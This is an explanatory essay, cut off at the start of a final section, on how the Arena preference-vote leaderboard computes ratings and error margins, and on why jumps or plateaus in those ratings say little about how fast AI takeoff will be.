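# What jumps on preference-vote leaderboards show, and do not show, about AI takeoff speed

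## How vote-based leaderboards work and what takeoff speed means

A vote-based leaderboard ranks AI models by people's preferences. Visitors to a website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a numerical rating for each AI model. The largest such leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. AI companies cite their place on it when they release a model, and the press follows it closely.

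Some observers use leaderboards to judge the pace of AI progress. When a new model scores far above the previous best, they take the jump as a sign that progress is accelerating and that "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human-level usefulness to AI far beyond it, will be fast. When the top scores bunch together, others conclude that progress has slowed. Both inferences depend on what a rating measures and which meaning of takeoff speed the observer has in mind.

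### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor writes a prompt on any subject, since the site sets no questions of its own. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can vote at once or carry on the conversation with both models until one of them looks better. There are four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote, as Arena's *How It Works* explains to newcomers. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, any vote that a visitor casts after seeing the names has no effect on the ranking, and the site draws new models after every vote. (Some of the names turn out to be codenames, because companies also test unreleased models there.)

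Hiding the models' names keeps voters from rewarding a brand. Voters compare pairs of answers because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the platform's methods. One person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give five, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

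Later evidence supports them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because voters had become harder to please. The average share was 17.1 percent. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

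Chen and colleagues estimate that, across the whole site, a model drawn from the battles of August 2024 should score about 78 percent against one drawn from those of May 2023, which is a large improvement. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Tracking satisfaction alone would have missed fifteen months of progress that comparisons between models showed.

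### From a Berkeley project to a company

Arena began in April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard after about a week of voting. It covered nine models and 4,700 votes, and Vicuna-13B, a chat model that LMSYS itself had made, ranked first. By January 2024, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English.

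The project moved to its own website in September 2024, a change that LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described as a graduation. It became a company in spring 2025 and renamed itself Arena in January 2026, having decided that it had outgrown the "LM", for "language model", in its old name. By then it also ranked systems that make images and video. In June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards (Arena, 2026). The text leaderboard is much smaller. On 22 November 2026, it listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

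Arena now also sells detailed evaluations to companies, including makers of AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this service had annualized revenue of $100 million.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest way to rank the models would be to count how often each one wins. That goes wrong as soon as they face different opponents, because a model that meets only weak rivals will collect wins cheaply. Chess had the same problem, and Arena at first borrowed the solution from chess, the Elo rating system. Each competitor has a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one beats the other:

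P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50 percent chance of winning a vote. The 400 is a convention that sets the size of a point, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Gaps that look large on a leaderboard can be small in votes, as the conversions below show.

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
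| 7 points | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 24 points | 1.15 to 1 | 53.4% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The two smallest gaps come from the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of second place and 24 ahead of seventh. With a 24-point lead, it would win about 53 of every 100 direct votes against the seventh-place model.

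Under the original Elo method, ratings moved after every battle:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S - E)

Here S is the result for A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is A's chance of winning as the formula predicted it, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. The tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Arena's own code, in which K is 4. When two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. A model that leads by 100 points gains only 1.4 for a win, because it was already the favorite, and drops 2.6 for a loss.

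This kind of update suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, because recent games count for more than old ones. Most AI models do not change after release, so giving recent results more weight is a drawback for a leaderboard. Two models with identical records can end up with different ratings because their wins came in a different order. A high K also makes the ratings jumpy, while a low K makes new models climb slowly. For a time, the organisers shuffled the battles into 1,000 random orders and combined the results, which steadied the scores but gave margins of error that were too wide.

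In December 2023 LMSYS stopped updating ratings after each vote, a change that its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes in detail. It adopted the Bradley-Terry model, which takes all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make those votes most likely. The win probability has the same form as before, and only the method of calculating the ratings differs. For any trial set of ratings, each vote adds a penalty of -log(p), where p is the probability the ratings implied for the result that occurred. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows quickly as p falls towards 0. The best ratings are those with the smallest total penalty. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles, the best ratings put A 100 points ahead. With hundreds of models, the ratings are a compromise among all the pairings. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

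With a Bradley-Terry fit, the order of the battles no longer matters. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains a more basic advantage. If a model has a true, fixed strength, the fit to all the data converges on it as votes accumulate. The running Elo score does not, because K is fixed and even the ten-thousandth battle still moves a rating noticeably. People still refer to a model's "Elo" on Arena, but the number has been a Bradley-Terry rating since the end of 2023. The current version can also adjust for the length and formatting of answers, which is called style control.

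### What the fit takes for granted

The new method assumes that each model stays the same. LMSYS had until then pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that means the older version would be expected to win 57 percent of votes between the two. This seemed to support many users' complaints that GPT-4 had got worse, but LMSYS was cautious because the March version had left the site before several newer models arrived. The two versions had therefore faced different opponents, and perhaps different voters with different questions. LMSYS returned the March version to the site, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

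Arena rates each version of a model separately. A version's rating may shift as votes come in, but the version itself cannot improve. The frontier, meaning the best score that any released model has reached so far, can therefore rise only when somebody releases a new model. As a result, the chart would show some jumps whatever the underlying trend, even if research advanced smoothly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, sets out three further assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. One is unbiased sampling, which means that the battles behind a rating should be a representative sample of how the model performs. The site can still show some pairs more often than others. Arena's designers deliberately gave more battles to pairs whose relative strength was uncertain, then weighted the votes to correct for the imbalance. The sample becomes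 biased when selection depends on the results, as when a company tests several versions in private and publishes only the best score.

Another is transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C, at a rate set by the rating gaps. If A wins 64 percent of the votes against B, and B wins 64 percent against C, each gap is 100 points, so A should be 200 points above C and win 76 percent of the votes against it. But it is possible for A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each with 64 percent, perhaps because one model is strong at code, another at fiction and another at advice, and each pairing happens to draw different questions. With equal numbers of battles, the fit would then give all three the same rating and wrongly predict 50 percent for every pair. In practice the approximation is usually much better. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates implied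 by the first ratings with the actual ones and found that they agreed fairly well.

The comparisons must also form a connected network, so that a chain of them links any two models. Few people have any reason to compare a chatbot from 2023 with one from late 2026, so the rating gap between such models may rest on no direct votes. The gap is then calculated from votes between the old model and slightly newer ones, between those and newer ones still, and so on up to the present. If the chain broke, the ratings of all the recent models could move up or down together by any number of points without contradicting any vote.

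Even with the network intact, the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating leaves every predicted win rate the same, because the formula uses only the difference R_B - R_A. Chiang and colleagues therefore set one model's coefficient to zero and measure the others relative to it. A rating of 1,527 has no meaning by itself, since it is not a percentage and no number on the scale marks human ability.

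Comparing ratings published at different dates can be misleading. On the leaderboard of November 2026, where both models appear, Vicuna-33B ranks 375th and the smaller Vicuna-13B ranks 393rd. But Vicuna-33B's rating in December 2023 was 1,093, well below the 1,169 with which Vicuna-13B led in May 2023. The models they were rated against had changed. An Elo update adds to the winner's rating exactly what it subtracts from the loser's, so the average stays the same, and the nine ratings on the first leaderboard do average almost exactly 1,000. Vicuna-13B was far above average among nine small open models, but by December the field included several versions of GPT-4. A historical chart of progress on Arena therefore needs ratings from a single fit, or at least some models that appear at both dates and can link the two scales.

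### What takeoff speed means

Writers on AI disagree about when takeoff begins and ends, and about whether to measure it in abilities or in economic effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses on the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at practically every intellectual task. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The terms reflect how much time people would have to react, which ranges from enough for a parliament to pass several rounds of laws to barely enough to call a session.

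In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018), a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), looked instead at what happens before the most powerful systems exist. In his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only relative to a faster takeoff. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year.

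Christiano thinks slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. He argues that somebody will therefore build AI slightly short of transformative first, and that it will already be valuable enough to speed up the economy a great deal. The argument depends on that last claim. If AI just short of the threshold is nearly as useful as AI beyond it, the four-year doubling comes first. But if the weaker systems lack some ability they need to be very useful, the world could look fairly ordinary until shortly before transformative AI arrives.

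A weakness of output-based tests is that their results depend on AI's share of the economy as well as on how AI develops. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely raises total output. If it makes up 1 percent of output and triples within a year, total output rises by 2 percent; at 30 percent, the same tripling adds 60 percent. AI could therefore develop gradually for many years and still fail Christiano's test because its share of the economy stayed small until near the end.

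Partly for this reason, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff in tasks. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100 percent. AI could "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritized it, whether or not they actually do. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson admits that the 20 percent threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5 percent through one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, and by 50 percent the transformation might be well under way. However, nobody has a practical way to measure what fraction of the world's cognitive tasks AI could do.

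The definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI reaches the 20 percent mark in one year, 100 percent two years later, and superintelligence eight months after that, and that world output completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling. This would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms and a slow one by Christiano's test. By Davidson's measure it would last two years, a little less than his model's median forecast of about three. Many people living through it would call it fast. A claim that a leaderboard result points to "fast takeoff" therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

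### Level, rate and acceleration

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by an average speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms, needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks rather than a fifth of them. The best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten, though anything from one to eight seems plausible to Davidson. In a simple version of the calculation, human investment alone raises effective compute by about half a power of ten a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. A fuller model of the bottlenecks in human research and investment stretches that to about twelve. When the model also lets AI automate part of the work of improving AI, the figure drops to about five. (The three-year median comes from running the model over many combinations of uncertain assumptions.)

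The time falls from twelve years to five because progress accelerates over the same distance. People usually have this acceleration in mind when they connect a leaderboard jump with takeoff, and it is easy to confuse with other kinds of good news about AI.

On a graph of the frontier rating over time, the height of the line is the level of capability, as far as votes can measure it, and the slope is the rate of progress. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope.

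In an invented example, the frontier stands at 1,400 points and has been rising by 10 points a month. In one scenario, a company releases a model 60 points above the old best, and the frontier then goes back to gaining 10 points a month. In another, there is no jump, but the frontier gains 20 points a month from the same day onward. The first scenario makes headlines on release day, when it leads by 1,460 points to 1,400. After six months the two are level at 1,520. After a year the second leads by 1,640 to 1,580, and its lead keeps growing. The frontier accelerated only in the second scenario, which had no jump.

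Real frontiers are harder to read because they move only when a new model comes out. The line is flat between releases and vertical at each one, so its slope at any one moment is not a useful measure of the rate of progress. Estimating a rate requires several releases, and detecting a change in the rate requires several before the change and several after it. The 78 percent score that Chen and colleagues calculated for August 2024 against May 2023 corresponds to a gap of roughly 220 points, or about 15 points a month over fifteen months. That was the pace of the average model in Arena's battles, not of the frontier, and two dates are not enough to determine whether the pace was rising or falling in between.

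The shape of a trend also depends on the units of the vertical axis. An economy that grows by a steady 3 percent a year adds more dollars every year, so its output curves upwards on a chart in dollars but forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. By Christiano's test, such an economy is not accelerating. Arena's scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning a vote, so a steady gain of 10 points a month multiplies the odds against any fixed older model by about 1.06 each month, or by ten in a little over three years. A straight line on an Arena chart is therefore compatible with either explosive growth or hardly any growth in some other quantity, such as the value of the work that AI can do.

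## The argument from a leaderboard jump to a faster takeoff

People who follow Arena draw conclusions from it about the pace of AI. In July 2024, the venture capitalist Tunguz asked what would happen once models stopped getting much better. In October, Tunguz compared the latest ratings with July's. The 100 best models had gained about 60 points in four months, and the top score had risen from 1,287 to 1,339. Small, medium and large models were still improving at a steady rate, and improvement among the very largest seemed to be speeding up. Tunguz took this as a sign of "a new high-growth S-curve" set off by bigger models and new reasoning methods.

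That is a claim of acceleration, and there is little evidence for it. A gain of 60 points in four months is 15 points a month, about as fast as the average model in Arena's battles improved between May 2023 and August 2024. The largest models' win rates had also risen less than the smallest models' (25.9 percent against 32.0 percent). The only remaining evidence of acceleration is an apparent bend in one group's curve.

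Writers use stronger language about single releases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro entered Arena in March 2025 about 40 points above its closest rivals, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, called this the largest jump in the leaderboard's history. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, ranked it second, behind GPT-4 Turbo's jump past Claude 1. Buntz (2025), in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, took the result to mean that the model was capable as well as pleasing to voters. A 40-point lead means winning about 56 of every 100 votes against the lower-rated model. Three months later, Google advertised an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro with a "24-point Elo score jump", which means winning about 53 of every 100 votes against the version it replaced.

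Lambert himself concluded only that "the pace of progress is staying high", which is a weaker claim than acceleration. He did not rely on Arena alone, since new models were also taking the lead every few weeks in tests of mathematics, software development and obscure knowledge.

The online magazine Aigazine looked at turnover instead. Leaders now keep first place on Arena for only about 35 days on average, and the magazine concluded that AI was moving faster than ever. But turnover is a poor measure of speed. If a new leader arrives every 35 days and beats the last one by 5 points, the top score rises about 52 points a year. One release in a year that beats the old best by 80 points is more progress, with only one change of leader.

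First place changes hands easily when the leaders are close together, and other observers think that closeness matters most. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey, says the top models are converging. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. That is a spread of 22 points, compared with roughly 97 for the top four in the previous year's edition. The report expects companies to compete more on cost and reliability as a result, though it also says that models improved rapidly in 2025. A summary from the United Nations University overstated the convergence by putting six companies within 25 points of each other, when the sixth, DeepSeek, was 79 points behind the first.

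The gap between companies' ratings can shrink while the top rating rises faster. By Stanford HAI's figures, the top rating was 1,322 in May 2023, 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026. It rose about 4 points a month in the first period and 7.5 a month in the second, so the same data that show convergence could also be read as showing acceleration. The evidence for acceleration is weak, because there are only three readings and the first comes just after GPT-4's large jump, which makes the following months look slow.

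### Betting on first place

The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on which company or model will be "best" at the end of a month, and both settle the bet by Arena's text leaderboard, as DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains. Under the contract terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the winner is the model with the top rank at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen day. A tie goes to the model with the higher rating, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket checks at noon and breaks any remaining tie by the alphabetical order of the companies. Its market for December 2025 drew $36 million in trades.

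News reports of the odds can leave out Arena. In Taiwan, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70 percent chance of having October's best model, against 23 percent for Anthropic and under 1 percent for OpenAI. The article treats these odds as a judgment of each company's strength in developing AI and never mentions that a vote-based leaderboard decides the bet. The odds also don't show how far ahead any company is, because traders can be 97 percent sure of the winner even when the winning margin is only a few points on the leaderboard.

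One market, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, comes closer to the question of pace. It lists bets on how high the top rating will climb by the end of 2026, and had drawn about $95,000.

### Five premises

Tunguz and Lambert write about the pace of progress, and neither mentions takeoff. To argue from a jump on Arena to a faster takeoff, whether in Bostrom's, Christiano's or Davidson's sense, someone would need to establish five things.

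1. The rise is real, rather than noise or a change of method. This is false if the new model's lead lies within the margin of error and melts away as more votes arrive. It is also false if Arena changed its calculation between the two dates, or if the ratings come from two different scales.

2. Selection or tuning to the voters did not produce the rise. A company can publish only the luckiest of many private versions, or train a model on the kinds of prompts and answers that win votes on Arena. The rating then goes up by more than the model has improved. Lambert points out that GPT-4 Turbo set its record when companies were hardly training for Arena, so jumps from different years may have different causes.

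3. The rise reflects better answers, rather than style or subject mix, on a scale where equal gaps mean equal gains. The premise fails if the new model wins because its answers are longer or better laid out, or because voters have started asking more questions in its best subject. It also fails if a point is worth more ability at one height of the scale than at another. When most questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, for instance, a large improvement may barely affect the votes.

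4. What voters reward is the ability that takeoff depends on. Tunguz's sample question for a battle was about the difference in texture between two kinds of apple, and a model could get better at such questions without getting any better at running a month of AI research. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of the rankings, carries a note that they reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. If the two come apart, a jump in ratings has no bearing on takeoff.

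5. One step above trend shows that the trend has steepened, and a steeper trend means a faster takeoff. The first half is false if the frontier goes back to its old slope after the jump. The second half is false if whatever steepened the trend runs out before takeoff begins. It is also false if faster progress now only makes takeoff start sooner, without making it any shorter.

Because the argument depends on all five premises, moderate doubts about each one add up. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, to use an invented figure, the chance that all five were true would be only about one third. A premise can also be partly true. For example, tuning might account for half of a 40-point rise and better answers for the other half. If a premise is completely false, the jump is no longer evidence for a fast takeoff, but it is not evidence for a slow one either.

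### From a flat leaderboard to a slow takeoff

*AI scaling hits diminishing returns*, an unsigned online document, draws the opposite inference, arguing at length that progress has slowed since GPT-4. Its main claim is that nothing since has matched the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though companies spend far more on training, because each extra dollar now buys less improvement. It concludes that transformative AI is probably not near. The evidence includes an Arena chart, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since the document also cites stock prices, interest rates and economists' growth forecasts.

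Someone could also argue from Arena alone that the top ratings have hardly moved, so AI has hardly improved and takeoff will be slow. This argument needs the last three premises above just as much as the argument from a jump does. Flat ratings mean flat ability only if the scale is even, so that a real improvement would still show up in the votes. They matter for takeoff only if voters reward the relevant abilities, and models might be getting much better at week-long programming projects that nobody can judge from two chat answers. The argument also assumes that a few flat months mean the trend has slowed, but the frontier is always flat between releases.

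Noise and gaming are a smaller worry here, but they can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If luck and selection inflated the old leader's rating by 20 points, a new model that is truly 20 points better will only match that rating.

Even if takeoff is not near, it could still be fast. Slow progress today would delay the start of takeoff, but how long takeoff lasts depends on what happens after it starts. The document makes an exception for feedback loops in which AI improves AI, and most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about those loops. Including them more than halved Davidson's estimate of how long takeoff would last. A plateau before they take hold could be followed by either a short takeoff or a long one.

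Anyone who cites Arena as evidence about AI progress should therefore apply the same standard to jumps and plateaus. A skeptic who dismisses a 40-point jump because votes measure charm cannot then cite a year of flat scores as proof that AI has stalled. It is equally inconsistent for an enthusiast to celebrate jumps but dismiss every plateau on the grounds that voters can no longer tell good models apart. The enthusiast does have a partial defense if the scale compresses differences near the top, because a large jump there would reflect a bigger improvement than the score suggests, and a plateau would be less informative.

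### How much one jump should change a forecast

Even when a jump is evidence of acceleration, it may be weak evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress is accelerating and an 80 percent chance that it is steady. The share of major releases that beat the old best rating by 25 points or more is 30 percent under steady progress and 40 percent under acceleration. A company then releases a model that is 25 points ahead.

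Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are accelerating, and the jump happens in 8 of those 20. The other 80 are steady, and the jump happens in 24 of them. The forecaster must be in one of the 32 worlds with a jump, and 8 of those are accelerating, so the chance of acceleration has risen from 20 percent to 25 percent.

The update is small because jumps are nearly as common under steady progress as under acceleration. Its size depends only on the ratio between the two percentages, here 4 to 3. If such jumps followed 3 percent of releases under steady progress and 4 percent under acceleration, the answer would still be 25 percent. So it matters less than it seems whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was the largest ever or the second largest, because a record can be rare under both steady progress and acceleration. If the figures were instead 5 percent under steady progress and 40 percent under acceleration,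 one jump would raise the forecaster's estimate from 20 percent to 67 percent.

Knowing what caused a jump makes it more informative. Suppose that noise, selection and style together produce a 25-point rise after 20 percent of releases, whatever the trend. Real improvement independently produces one after 12.5 percent of releases under steady progress and 25 percent under acceleration. Together, these give the original 30 and 40 percent. A forecaster who confirmed that the improvement was real would raise the probability of acceleration to 33 percent instead of 25.

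Releases without a jump are also evidence, though they rarely make the news. Each one slightly lowers the odds of acceleration, because it is more likely under steady progress (70 percent) than under acceleration (60 percent). Suppose ten releases bring three jumps, the share expected under steady progress. A forecaster who updates only on the jumps raises the probability of acceleration to 37 percent, almost double the starting point, while one who updates on all ten releases lowers it slightly, to 17 percent.

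So far the argument concerns only acceleration, and getting from there to takeoff speed requires another inference. If the forecaster gives fast takeoff a 50 percent chance when progress is accelerating and a 30 percent chance when it is steady, the first jump raises the overall chance of fast takeoff from 34 to 35 percent.

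## Ranks, ratings and error margins: when a jump is a jump

Using a leaderboard jump as evidence about takeoff speed assumes, first, that the jump is real. Headlines usually give a model's rank, which is a poor guide to the size of a jump because the leading models' ratings are so close. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, first place had 1,527 points, tenth 1,501 and fifteenth 1,493. The leader would win only about 55 of every 100 direct votes against the fifteenth-place model.

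The effect of a 10-point change on a model's rank depends on where the model stands. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 would rise from fifteenth to a tie for seventh with 10 more points. Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from fifth to twelfth with 10 fewer, but the same loss would move the leader only to second.

A 10-point gain takes only a small shift in votes, raising a model's expected share of the vote against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just entered in eighth place, with 5,216 votes by IT之家's count. If about 75 of its defeats had been wins, it would have gained roughly 10 points and tied for third.

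A model can also drop in rank without losing points. In IT之家's digest for the week before, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 20th with 1,487 points. A week later it had 1,488 points but was 22nd, because three new models had entered above it. GLM 5.3 fell from 28th to 30th while its rating stayed at 1,482. A sudden change in a company's rank is therefore weak evidence about progress unless the ratings changed too.

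### What the margins cover

Arena gives each rating a 95 percent confidence interval as its margin of error. If the same crowd voted again many times and Arena calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would produce.

In the first week of September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1,507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 in second with 1,505 ± 4. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 6.4 points. Fable 5 led by 2 points, so its true rating could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 points below Opus 4.6's to 8 points above it. The chance that it was higher was a little under three in four.

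The common shortcut of calling two models tied whenever their intervals overlap is too strict. On the November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,520 ± 5 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1,511 ± 6. Their intervals overlap between 1,515 and 1,517, but the 9-point gap is larger than the combined margin of 7.8, so Argon's lead is probably real.

Error margins shrink slowly, because halving one takes about four times as many votes. Fable 5's margin was 8 points in July, on 7,252 votes, 5 points in September, on 27,189, and 4 points by late November, on 45,315. New models therefore have their widest margins when they make the news. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,527 had a margin of 10 points, on 4,262 votes, so its seven-point lead over Argon could easily have been luck. Carbon would need roughly 25,000 votes before a lead of that size meant much.

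### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order of the top-ranked models.

Trying every possible set of votes to delete would take far too long, so the researchers fitted the ratings to all the votes and picked two models with close ratings. For each vote, they estimated how much removing it would change the gap between them. They then deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to see whether the order had flipped. Refitting rules out false alarms, although the method can miss some flips.

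Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the leader. The models that swapped places were both preview versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of them had lost to a far weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the two votes were the most damaging in the whole set, and random deletions would hardly ever have such an effect. The ratings did not move far either. For a model with 5,000 votes against close rivals, deleting one unexpected loss adds about 0.14 points, so the two previews must have been nearly tied to begin with. The same method can change the top team in a set of 109,892 professional basketball games by deleting 17 of them, which does not mean that basketball results are random.

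The most robust dataset was MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Changing the leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and better judges made the difference. That may be right, but MT-bench also covered only six models, and a short list is less likely to have two nearly equal models at the top.

It is more troubling for Arena that its error margins don't fully protect against the problem. In some of the datasets, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for confidence intervals, but lost that status when a small share of the votes was removed. This is a good reason to distrust claims about which model is first, but a much weaker objection to a 40-point jump. At 0.14 points per deleted vote, erasing a jump that size would take nearly 300 deletions.

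### Ratings that move while models stand still

Arena refits all its ratings as votes arrive, so an old model's rating can change because of battles between other models.

In an invented example, model A wins 64 percent of its votes against model B, which puts it 100 points ahead. Model C is then added and wins 76 percent against B, which implies a 200-point lead over B. That would put C 100 points ahead of A, so it should win 64 percent of their battles, but it wins 70 percent. If each pair has the same number of battles, the ratings that best fit all three results put C 218 points above B and A 86 points above B. A's lead over B has shrunk by 14 points, even though neither model has changed and A still beats B as often as before.

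Retiring a model has a similar effect, because the remaining models are compared with a different mix of opponents. The retired model's old votes stay in the calculation, but Arena can't collect new ones. In July 2025, Arena refined the weights that correct for uneven numbers of battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The new weights widened the margins, which produced more ties.

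The whole scale can shift as well, because it depends on one reference model. In the version of Arena's calculation that Huang and colleagues describe, the reference model is Mixtral 8x7B, an old model fixed at 1,114 points. If new votes made Mixtral look 3 points stronger relative to all the other models, their ratings would drop by 3 points.

### A lead of "2.7 percent"

Percentages of a rating are meaningless because they depend on the choice of 1,114. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* nevertheless put the United States 2.7 percent ahead of China in March 2026. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

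Huang and colleagues gave Mixtral zero points in their own analysis instead of 1,114. On that scale, the same two models would have 389 and 350 points, and the American lead would be 11 percent. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, just as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

The 39-point gap means that the American model should win about 55.6 percent of direct votes, a modest lead that "2.7 percent" makes sound like next to nothing. The percentage also misleads over time, because a constant lead appears to shrink as ratings climb. The same 39-point lead over a rival with 1,100 points would come out as 3.5 percent.

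### Two changes of method in 2026

On 13 January 2026, Arena finished overhauling the system that decides which votes count. Its filters remove conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name, as well as low-quality data. Arena had been applying these filters inconsistently, and the overhaul corrected that. Arena said the rankings barely changed, but warned of larger swings for models and leaderboards with few votes.

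A filter changes a model's rating when the model's record in the discarded votes differs from its record in the rest. Suppose a model has won 52 percent of 5,000 votes, and a filter discards 500 of them, of which the model won 62 percent. That leaves it with 50.9 percent of the remaining 4,500 votes, and its rating falls by about 8 points. A tenth is a realistic share to discard, since Arena's filter for repeated prompts was removing around 10 percent of all submitted votes when Arena tightened it in July 2025.

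With the change of 12 May 2026, Arena's leaderboards began counting votes from battles that start as ordinary chats with a single model. Since March, Arena had been converting 10 percent of these chats into battles partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the next message.

Arena found two biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. It corrected for both by adding two terms to the calculation. In these battles, the left model's chance of winning now depends on

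R_left - R_right + d + s

where d is a bonus, in rating points, for being on the left. The term s is a bonus for coming from the same company as the earlier answers, and it turns negative when the right-hand model is the one with that advantage. Arena estimates both from the votes, together with the ratings. If the left answer won 52 percent of battles between equally good models, for example, d would be about 14 points.

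The company bias was a greater threat to the ratings than the position bias. The position bias roughly cancels out for a model that appears on the left half the time, but the company bias would repeatedly favor a company whose models people often choose for ordinary chats. The correction should remove most of this advantage, provided the bias is about the same size for every company.

The converted chats also contain longer and harder questions, with more programming, which may suit some models better than others. They produce no ties, because Arena ignores these battles when the visitor skips the vote, and this can widen the gaps between ratings. A model that wins 45 battles, loses 35 and ties 20 is about 35 points ahead if each tie counts as half a win, but about 44 points ahead if the ties are left out.

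Arena expected scores to "shift slightly". It also added the votes from March to May gradually, over about a month, so no single date separates the old series from the new one. A few points of any difference between a top rating from early spring 2026 and one from that summer may have nothing to do with AI progress.

### Did Claude Fable 5 get worse?

Some people read a falling rating as proof that a company has quietly made its model worse. For example, the website *Arena AI Model ELO History* charts the highest-rated flagship of each major company to expose "hidden nerfing", and presents any decline between releases as degradation.

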